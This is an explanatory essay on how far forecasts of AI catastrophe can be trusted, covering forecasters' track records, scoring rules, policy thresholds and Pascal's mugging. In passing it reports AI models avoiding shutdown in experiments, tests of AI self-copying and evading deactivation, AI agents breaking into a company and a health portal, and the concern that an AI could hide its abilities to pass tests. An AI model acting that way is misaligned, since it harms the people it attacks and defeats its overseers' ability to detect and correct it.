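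They also reported that a graph they had published was wrong. The length of programming tasks that AI could handle was growing at 66 percent of the pace shown on the original graph, but at 104 percent of the pace on the corrected one.

In August 2026 the same team raised its overall estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This doesn't show that AI sped up by that much, because the team had dropped some older predictions, including test scores for mid-2025, one of which had clearly been too high. The team also reports that it wrongly expected the public to care much more about AI by now and the Chinese government to merge the country's leading AI projects.

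All this evidence concerns how fast AI is improving. A commenter on the first grading, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, notes on LessWrong that nobody can grade the scenario's claims about alignment in the same way, because a misaligned model may seem aligned until something goes wrong. Those claims matter most for the risk, and they remain almost untested.

### When dates move

In December 2024, the combined forecast of users of the forecasting website Metaculus was a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2031. By February 2026, these dates had moved later, to 2029 and 2033, according to *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026). The AI Futures Project's dates also moved later during 2025, then slightly earlier in 2026.

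Some movement in a forecast date is normal, although sceptics often treat a receding date as proof that the forecasters don't know what they are doing. If a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited, her even-odds date is always about six and a half years away. It recedes by a year every year without any mistake on her part. Metaculus's date receded by two years in fourteen months, which is somewhat faster, but that shift is small compared with the decades by which the date had moved earlier since 2020.

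A better complaint is that a whole forecast can depend on one bad guess. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report that estimated when AI would transform the economy, based on how much computing power that might take. A retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted by another commenter on the LessWrong grading, finds that she was close on spending and chip prices. But it also finds that algorithms improved by about 200 percent a year, when she had assumed about 30 percent. Over five years, her rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the actual rate by about 243. She had said she was least sure of this number. Her error made AI seem further away than it was, while critics usually accuse people worried about AI of the opposite mistake.

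### Records outside AI

The rationalist community and the overlapping effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, often cite covid-19 as a success. Some members were discussing the virus in January 2020 and stocking up in February, while many officials and journalists still compared it to flu. In his essay *Seeing the Smoke*, published on 27 February, Jacob Falkovich told readers to stop waiting for permission to take the disease seriously. He was right, and ahead of most of the public. But the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency four weeks earlier, and American share prices had already fallen by about 12 percent from their peak. The community acted sooner than most people on a danger that specialists and investors were also noticing. That takes skill, but a different skill from foreseeing something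 that most specialists doubt.

Effective altruism's worst failure came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In September 2022 his charitable fund had offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. The fund's staff specialised in unlikely disasters but didn't foresee the one in their own finances, and seven weeks after offering the prizes they resigned because the fund probably couldn't pay the grants it had promised.

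Defenders reply that professional investors such as Sequoia Capital also examined FTX and lost their money. That excuses effective altruism's leaders for missing the fraud, but *Time* reported in 2023 that colleagues had warned several of them about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before FTX collapsed. If so, they gave too little weight to warnings about a generous ally. An outsider could reasonably worry that they also judge friends who run AI companies too leniently.

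Eliezer Yudkowsky's early technology forecasts were badly wrong. In 1999 he guessed that molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive no later than 2010. In 2001 his new institute hoped to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. He was about 20 at the time and has since disowned much of what he wrote then, so these misses are weak evidence about how he reasons now. They still have some relevance because he expected a small project to leap ahead of the rest of the world, and his case for a fast takeoff still includes a similar expectation of sudden progress.

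Yudkowsky has done better since. In a debate with Paul Christiano around the start of 2022, he gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave 8 percent. AI did reach it, so their Brier scores were about 0.71 and 0.85. The result is some evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, by a ratio of 2 to 1, but both men had thought it unlikely.

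Prominent sceptics have also made wrong predictions. Yann LeCun said in January 2022 that even a vastly larger language model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were answering such questions correctly within a couple of years.

These anecdotes don't show how often someone's predictions are right, because friends remember the correct ones and critics remember the wrong ones. An anecdote is most useful when the past mistake it describes resembles a step in the person's current argument.

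### What has become of the cruxes?

Nearly all the questions from the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned people run until 2030, and there seems to be no published scoring yet. The answer to some may already be yes, depending on who judges them. One was whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples, from different fields, of AI models pursuing goals such as avoiding shutdown as a means to something else. The median concerned participant gave this a 65 percent chance and the median sceptic 14 percent. Researchers have since published several experiments of roughly this kind. But one participant had complained that the forecast was "essentially meaningless" because everything depended on who decided what counted.

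A yes would favour the concerned group's short-range forecasts over the sceptics' by 65 to 14, or nearly 5 to 1. Yet both groups said it would hardly change their estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant would stay at 21 percent, and the median sceptic would rise from 0.10 to 0.15 percent.

The sceptics sometimes expected more of AI than the concerned group did. They gave it a 20 percent chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, compared with the concerned group's 10 percent, and were slightly more confident about its progress in programming. If AI does solve such problems by then, the sceptics, whose median risk estimate was 0.12 percent, will have made the better forecast.

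A much better test of the two groups could be whether METR finds, by the end of 2030, that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The concerned group gave this a 25 percent chance, and the sceptics gave it 1 percent. Such a finding would therefore favour the concerned by 25 to 1, while the absence of one would favour the sceptics by 99 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1.

In July 2026, AI agents under test broke into an outside company. This might have changed some people's estimates, but it is unclear whether it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel last estimated the risk of catastrophe a month before the break-in, and the 2023 participants don't appear to have published new figures. Individual warnings since then don't show whether estimates changed, because most come from people who were already worried. The break-in alone would not answer the METR question either,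 since that requires a finding about all three abilities.

Forecasters do change their minds about AI in general. The institute asked the same people in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are at 7 and electricity at 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them fell by about half. Both groups were responding to events. But a technology can be as important as electricity without killing anyone, so we can infer little about their risk estimates from these ratings.

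### Why records cannot settle the matter

Suppose the next century passes without a catastrophe. Someone who had put the risk at 0.12 percent gave this outcome a probability of 99.88 percent, and someone who had put it at 20 percent gave it 80 percent. The likelihood ratio is

0.9988 / 0.80 ≈ 1.25.

After a century without a catastrophe, an outsider who had trusted the two forecasters equally would be about 56 percent confident in the sceptic. It would take 14 such centuries, each an independent test, to favour the sceptic by 20 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the concerned forecaster by about 167 to 1 (0.20 / 0.0012), but there might be no survivors to use that evidence.

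A century without catastrophe would be much stronger evidence against an extreme pessimist. Someone who had put the risk at 99.9 percent gave survival one chance in a thousand, so survival would favour the sceptic's forecast over his by about 1,000 to 1. Claims of near-certain doom are therefore testable in principle, especially when they come with an early date, whereas a 20 percent estimate is not, because survival is the likely outcome under it too.

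The Brier score doesn't help either, because for a given true risk, the expected score depends only on how many percentage points the forecast is off. If the true risk were 10 percent, forecasts of 20 and 0.12 percent would both be off by about ten points and have an expected score of about 0.10, even though the first is too high by a factor of two and the second is too low by a factor of more than eighty.

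Forecasts of smaller things can show who understands the pace of AI, but we still have to decide how much that understanding should count when judging the danger. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether, and how much, we should trust one side's estimate for 2100 if that side turns out to be mostly right about the AI of 2030. The near-zero correlations from the 2022 tournament suggest that the answer is "not much", at least for general accuracy. A forecaster who was right about AI because she understood why it would improve deserves more trust than one who guessed well, but we can't tell them apart by their scores.

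### Signs a reader can check

The most basic sign of good reasoning is a record of dated predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten a year and grades them publicly in the next edition. By its own count, 33 of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Anyone can look up the failures, which makes this record much better evidence than a reputation for insight. But the predictions came without probabilities, so nobody can tell whether getting 48 percent right is excellent because they were long shots or poor because they were safe bets.

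Forecasters can fake such a record by answering easy questions. A forecaster who scores 0.25 on ten hard questions, no better than a coin flip, can improve her average to 0.025 by answering ninety trivial ones correctly with 99 percent confidence. Vague wording also helps, since almost any event can later count as "growing tension over AI".

Selection can make a forecaster's record look better than it should, even when no one cheats. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, recommends Daniel Kokotajlo partly because a blog post Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 reads like a reasonable history of the next four years. That is impressive, but if a thousand people each called ten coin tosses, we would expect about one of them to get all ten right, and only that person would be famous. A reader can correct for this by looking at everything the person predicted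 and giving most weight to forecasts made after they became known for being right.

People who reason well also publish their errors. The AI Futures Project pointed out its own faulty graph and chose the less flattering average as its headline. In a later update, it admitted that it might unconsciously have picked numbers that confirmed its existing views. But people can also admit errors for show, conceding several harmless slips and never one that damages the main argument, so it is worth checking whether the conclusion changed. After the first grading, the project expected the takeoff in its scenario to come later than it had written. It is also worth checking who did the grading, since people who grade their own work can drop a question or redefine success without meaning to deceive.

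Another good sign is that the person says in advance what would change their mind. The outside grader did this in his scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027. He rates three of the eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided, and he lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict so that readers can hold him to it later.

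Even sincere promises to change a risk estimate in response to future events are less reliable than they look. In the 2023 collaboration, concerned participants considered how their estimates would change if two AI disasters caused large and rising death tolls by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median participant said their estimate would rise to 37 percent. After an hour or more, the median answer was 17 percent, which was lower than their starting estimate. The concerned participants also expected new government policies to make little difference, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because governments had begun to pay attention.

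An insincere person can say they would change their mind under a condition that will never be met, or that will be met too late to matter. A sceptic might say they will worry once AI has killed a million people, and a pessimist might say they will relax only when someone proves mathematically that superintelligence is safe. Neither condition is useful. A reader can ask how likely the person thinks the condition is, and whether they changed their mind the last time one of their conditions was met.

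Finally, someone who understands a dispute should be able to describe the other side's case in terms that side would accept. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this an "ideological Turing test". One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration, under the pseudonym Blake, wrote a version of his opponents' case that even imitated their irritation, beginning "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding". But nobody asked his opponents whether they accepted it, so a reader should look for descriptions that the other side has confirmed.

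A passable summary of the opposing arguments is now the easiest of these signs to fake, because a language model can write one in seconds. A person can also memorise the arguments, or get approval from an unusually generous opponent. A live conversation is a harder test because the opponent can ask what the argument implies for a case that neither of them has prepared, and someone who has only learned the phrases will soon get it wrong.

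## Are the probabilities reliable enough to act on?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone knows which forecasts of catastrophe were accurate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, think estimates of existential risk should play no part in those decisions. They made their case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They republished it in October 2026 because such estimates were getting more attention than ever but, in their view, had not become more rigorous.

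### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could convince someone who doubts her probability. She could point to past cases, as car insurers do. Two insurers with different data might disagree by 20 percent about a driver's risk, but their estimates would be close enough for their business. For an AI catastrophe, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these shows whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

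She could also rely on a tested theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how rare large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters of AI have no such theory. Some assume that AGI would need about as many computations as a human brain, but this is a much weaker basis for a forecast, and it doesn't help predict who would control the AGI.

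That leaves judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities based on it "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. The forecasters' written explanations contained speculation, not quantitative models. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

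They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because the usual scores barely penalise people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that she reports 1 percent for anything less likely than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

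This result depends on the mix of questions, though. Suppose both forecasters face 1,000 unrelated events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly, none will happen. If the second forecaster were right to give each event a 1 percent chance, the probability of none happening would be only about 0.004 percent (0.99^1000), so a test made up entirely of very unlikely events would quickly show that her estimates were too high. But nobody seems to have tested forecasters of AI risk this way, and skill at judging other unlikely events might not carry over to AI.

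Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how it will affect the economy, because people can check those within a few years. Narayanan also advises the LEAP panel, and they say in the preface to the republished essay that he considers it extremely valuable. His support for LEAP is consistent with their argument, although the panel also publishes the kind of catastrophe estimate they distrust.

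*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that tries to get around the lack of past cases by starting with smaller disasters. AI systems forecast harms from AI that range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. The forecast chance of the largest disaster is less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses, which may reveal something about the larger ones. Small asteroids are a useful guide to large ones because both obey the same physics. But an AI takeover may have little in common with a thousand deaths from faulty medical software, so a forecaster could be right about every small disaster and still be badly wrong about a takeover.

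### Does every decision imply a number?

Doing nothing is also a choice, so someone who refuses to state a probability still implicitly relies on one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large trials to calculate the danger from, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. People who manage risks often have only rough, disputed estimates from experts.

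Suppose a measure would do as much harm as a million deaths, but would halve the risk of AI killing all 8.3 billion people. On average it saves more lives than it costs if

risk × 0.5 × 8.3 billion > 1 million,

which is true whenever the risk is above 0.024 percent. A minister who rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if she has never named a figure.

She may instead doubt that the measure would work, in which case her refusal implies nothing about the size of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument, saying that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. But that is also a claim about the probability of catastrophe. In a discussion of the essay on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asks how they can be so sure of it if nobody can estimate the risk. He accepts their advice to choose policies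 that help even if the risk is negligible, but adds that the policies should also help if it is high.

Even Narayanan and Kapoor use a rough probability to tell optimism from pessimism. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a risk estimate of 15 percent, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which implies a limit of roughly 0.015 percent.

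The reply about implied numbers is therefore right that a minister can't avoid making assumptions about the risk, but it doesn't show that those assumptions justify imposing heavy burdens on other people.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their objection on the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An investor may act on a hunch with her own money, but a government that bans companies from publishing their AI models has to explain the ban to the people who would have used them. The median expert's estimate of 5 percent is a poor explanation if the expert can't say where the number came from. They conclude that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction.

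Someone worried about AI can answer that doing nothing also imposes on everyone the controversial belief that the danger is small enough to accept. If a company's product might kill its neighbours, the neighbours' freedom is at stake as well as the company's. This is a good answer, and it makes it hard to put the whole burden of proof on one side. But it supports restrictions only if there is some reason, beyond an unsupported probability estimate, to think the product might kill them.

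Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a more flexible standard in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). A measure needs more justification if it responds to harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Under this standard, a legislature could openly vote for a cheap precaution on disputed evidence, while an emergency order to stop all AI research would need a very strong case. That case could include test results, incidents and a mechanism that outsiders can examine, but not an implied probability, which only reflects what someone has already assumed.

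The way experts present their estimates makes matters worse. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that most probabilities people meet in daily life, such as the chance of rain or of surviving an operation, come from an established method. If a financial adviser told you that your savings had a 0.05 percent chance of being wiped out, you would be angry to learn that she had guessed. When an AI researcher says "20 percent", many listeners will likewise assume it was calculated.

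### Uncertainty is not safety

Some people go further and treat the lack of reliable forecasts as a reason not to worry. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, and that it was still good that people went ahead with them. He calls extinction from AI a "distant possibility", like every other specific future we might imagine.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies with a story about a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what it was going to do, but nobody would conclude that it was harmless. We also couldn't reassure ourselves by listing a hundred things the aliens might want to do and giving "kill us" a 1 percent chance, because a longer list would lower that number without changing anything about the aliens.

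Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't justify a very low estimate, but it doesn't justify a high one either. He suggests 50 percent for a claim we know nothing about, but that rule fails when there are more than two possible outcomes. The starship example also isn't neutral, because anyone who can build such a ship is already far more powerful than we are, while people still disagree about whether AI ever will be.

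Cowen's argument works better against confident plans than against worry. If nobody can predict what AI will do, the effects of a worldwide ban on developing it are also hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the estimates but don't commit the fallacy, because they still want governments to prepare for harm from AI.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that an estimate can be too low even if every step behind it looks correct. An argument can only tell you how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is sound. To get the overall risk, you also have to allow for a flaw:

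risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

Say a sceptic has an argument that the risk from AI is 0.1 percent. You think there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and without it you would put the risk at 5 percent. Your estimate should be

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

This is almost six times the sceptic's figure, and most of it comes from the possibility that he has made a mistake.

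The same correction lowers high estimates. If an argument puts the risk at 50 percent, but you think it has a 60 percent chance of being flawed and would otherwise put the risk at 1 percent, you get

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 1% = 20.6%.

Here you doubt the argument much more, yet the estimate falls by less than a factor of three. A small error can easily multiply a low probability, but a high one stays fairly high unless you are nearly sure that the argument for it fails. To lower the estimate from 50 percent to 2 percent, you would have to be about 98 percent sure that the argument fails.

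Ord and his co-authors developed the idea for particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One influential analysis put the danger from the RHIC, an American accelerator, at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk. The safety case did have a gap. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for the fact that nobody could have observed its destruction. Nobody noticed the gap until the accelerator had been running for five years. In this case the mistake was harmless, and the corrected estimate was even lower.

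The legal paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts judging such experiments. It reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the safety of a later accelerator, once spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. No human reasoning is reliable enough to support a probability that small, so a judge would learn more by asking how likely the physicists were to be wrong.

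Among estimates of AI risk, exactly zero is the easiest to criticise. The podcast host Prakash Narayanan (apparently no relation to Arvind) told the interviewer Liron Shapira, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, that the risk by 2050 is "literally zero". He argues that no single system can take control of the future, because many AI systems will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. Suppose this argument, if correct, would rule out catastrophe completely. Someone who was 95 percent sure it was correct, and would otherwise put the risk at 2 percent, should still put it at 0.1 percent, which is 5 percent of 2 percent.

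The correction has two weaknesses when applied to AI. First, the result depends mostly on the risk you would assume if the argument failed, which is usually what people disagree about. If you replace 5 percent with 0.2 percent in the sceptic's example, the total is 0.11 percent and the correction hardly matters. Second, the correction is easy to apply twice. A superforecaster who says 0.12 percent may already have allowed for the chance that her reasoning is wrong, and if so, raising her figure would count that chance again.

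A second argument reduces the problem if it is independent of the first. If the sceptic has two independent arguments for 0.1 percent, each with a 10 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 percent, and the total drops from 0.59 to about 0.15 percent. But "people will notice a dangerous AI in time" and "people will switch it off" are not independent, because both could fail if the AI hides what it is doing.

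### Which decisions depend on the number?

Even an accurate forecast may not be enough to decide what to do. Harford describes a computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but hadn't considered whether customers would want its mainframes or smaller machines such as laptops. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 7 percent would still have to find out where the risk came from and which measures would reduce it.

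A researcher commenting on the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter argues that the risk estimate matters only insofar as it affects specific choices, so we should first work out at what probability each choice would change. One of Hanania's readers thinks that 2 and 17 percent call for very similar policies, since in both cases we should try to cut the risk by several orders of magnitude. The goal is the same, but a 17 percent risk justifies giving up more to reach it than a 2 percent risk does.

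Compare two invented policies. The first is a programme of testing and incident reporting that costs 10 billion dollars and removes a hundredth of the risk of extinction. The second is a ten-year halt to AI development that removes a fifth of it. These are the average numbers of lives they would save among the 8.3 billion people alive today:

| Risk of extinction from AI | Lives saved by the programme | Cost per life saved | Lives saved by the halt |
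|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 100,000 | $100,000 | 2 million |
| 1% | 830,000 | $12,000 | 17 million |
| 20% | 17 million | $600 | 332 million |

American regulators value a saved life at more than 10 million dollars, so the programme is well worth its cost in every row. It would stop being worthwhile only if the risk were below about one in 100,000. Nobody knows whether the programme would remove a hundredth of the risk, but even if it removed only one ten-thousandth, it would still be worthwhile at a risk of 1 percent, because each life saved would cost about 1.2 million dollars.

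The halt is different because it delays whatever good AI would have done. Supporters of rapid development expect better medicine, higher productivity and less dangerous work, according to TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), and some also fear that China would overtake the United States. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one death in twenty, a ten-year delay costs 30 million lives. The halt would then save lives on average if the risk were above

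30 million / (0.2 × 8.3 billion) ≈ 1.8%.

Acting on the risk would be a mistake if its probability were 1 percent and clearly right if it were 20 percent. The two ways of averaging the sceptics' and the concerned group's estimates gave 1.7 and 10.1 percent, so in this case the choice of average alone would decide whether to act.

The threshold also changes a lot with the other assumptions. If AI would prevent one death in five, it rises to about 7 percent. If the halt removed only a fiftieth of the risk because other countries ignored it, the threshold would be 18 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reason to expect this. Inspectors could control nuclear weapons partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and they think rivals can match the best systems within months. A supporter of a halt could reply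 that the most advanced chips are also hard to make. A halt could also increase the danger by giving more careless developers the lead, and if it did, it would be wrong at any probability.

Restricting access to AI could also concentrate power. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that many people should have access to powerful AI, because he thinks tight control could lead to totalitarian rule. But he says he would reconsider if he really believed that an AI model by itself could pose a "material extinction risk", so for him this decision does depend on the probability.

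Measurement is worth even more if the estimates are unreliable, because better information could then change them the most. Narayanan and Kapoor agree on this point, and in *AI as Normal Technology* they call on governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal. They say both sides also accept transparency rules, audits and legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems for safety. Two sceptics with no background in AI, both long-standing critics of environmental alarm, reach a similar position in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. They recommend studying how a disaster could actually happen, and expect this to lead to familiar and fairly modest measures.

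Incident reporting looks sensible whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent, because an AI that breaks into a hospital's computers does harm even if it could never threaten humanity. But reporting still has to work in practice. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits to this duty. The break-in at Hugging Face might go unreported under a narrow reading of the law. Two other incidents, including a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026, became public only later.

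Under a plan tied to observed capabilities, a developer decides in advance what it will do if its AI passes a certain test or behaves in a certain way. People can follow such a plan without agreeing on the risk of extinction. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after what Zvi describes in *AI #188* as alignment failures. A sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent could have made the same decision about a product that didn't follow instructions. Such plans have little downside if the dangerous behaviour never appears.

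At 20 percent, though, they may not be enough. Someone who expects a fast takeoff will worry that an AI could pass every test and then become uncontrollable before the next one, or hide what it can do. She would want stricter limits, set well below the level she fears. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should prepare for a broad range of scenarios and build the institutions they would need to govern powerful AI. This would make stricter limits possible later without imposing them now. But the case depends on a real possibility that within ten years AI will change the world as much as farming or industry did, and a reader who rejects that possibility has less reason to pay for new institutions today.

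### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss can justify almost anything. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger says he will use magic powers to kill a trillion people unless you give him your wallet. Even if you think there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected loss from refusing is a thousand lives, so you should apparently hand it over. If you think the chance is lower, he can threaten more people.

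The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in parts of the AI safety community, where some people count everyone who might ever live. If that could be 10^16 people, a ten-year halt that led to 30 million deaths would be worthwhile even if the risk were only about one in 67 million. Nobody can rule out a risk that small, so the calculation would favor a halt whatever the evidence.

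The probabilities people usually discuss for AI don't require such reasoning. *Big Bang, Low Bar* rejects the mugging objection because the claimed risks are far from tiny. A 1 percent chance of losing everyone alive today amounts to 83 million expected deaths, counting only people alive today, and insuring a home against a fire less likely than that is considered sensible. Even 0.1 percent is well within the range of risks that people pay to avoid. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1 percent risk would have drastic implications but argue that the figure has no sound basis, so their objection concerns the evidence rather than the use of small probabilities.

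They also don't object to weighing probabilities against losses when the evidence is better. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they say this kind of reasoning is very good at showing how badly the world has prepared for pandemics. A 2019 report warned of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person a year in most countries, but governments mostly ignored such advice.

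There is no exact probability at which Pascal's mugging begins. Experts cited by Ord and his co-authors put the yearly chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion. Governments still reasonably spend money on studying such impacts, because astronomers know how one would happen and can check their figures. Without that kind of evidence, estimates below about one in a million deserve suspicion, since the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is usually far larger than the estimate. When an estimate is that small and poorly supported, an action may be as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it. Ord and his co-authors give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two possibilities cancel out.

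The mugging objection is stronger when a sceptic applies it to the action instead of the catastrophe. Even if the risk from AI is 10 percent, a single donation or a minor regulation might lower it by only one part in a billion. A small effect can still be worth pursuing, just as people have good reasons to vote even though one vote rarely decides an election. But a voter knows which candidate her vote helps. Someone who funds an obscure AI project because it might save the world should be able to explain why it is more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it.
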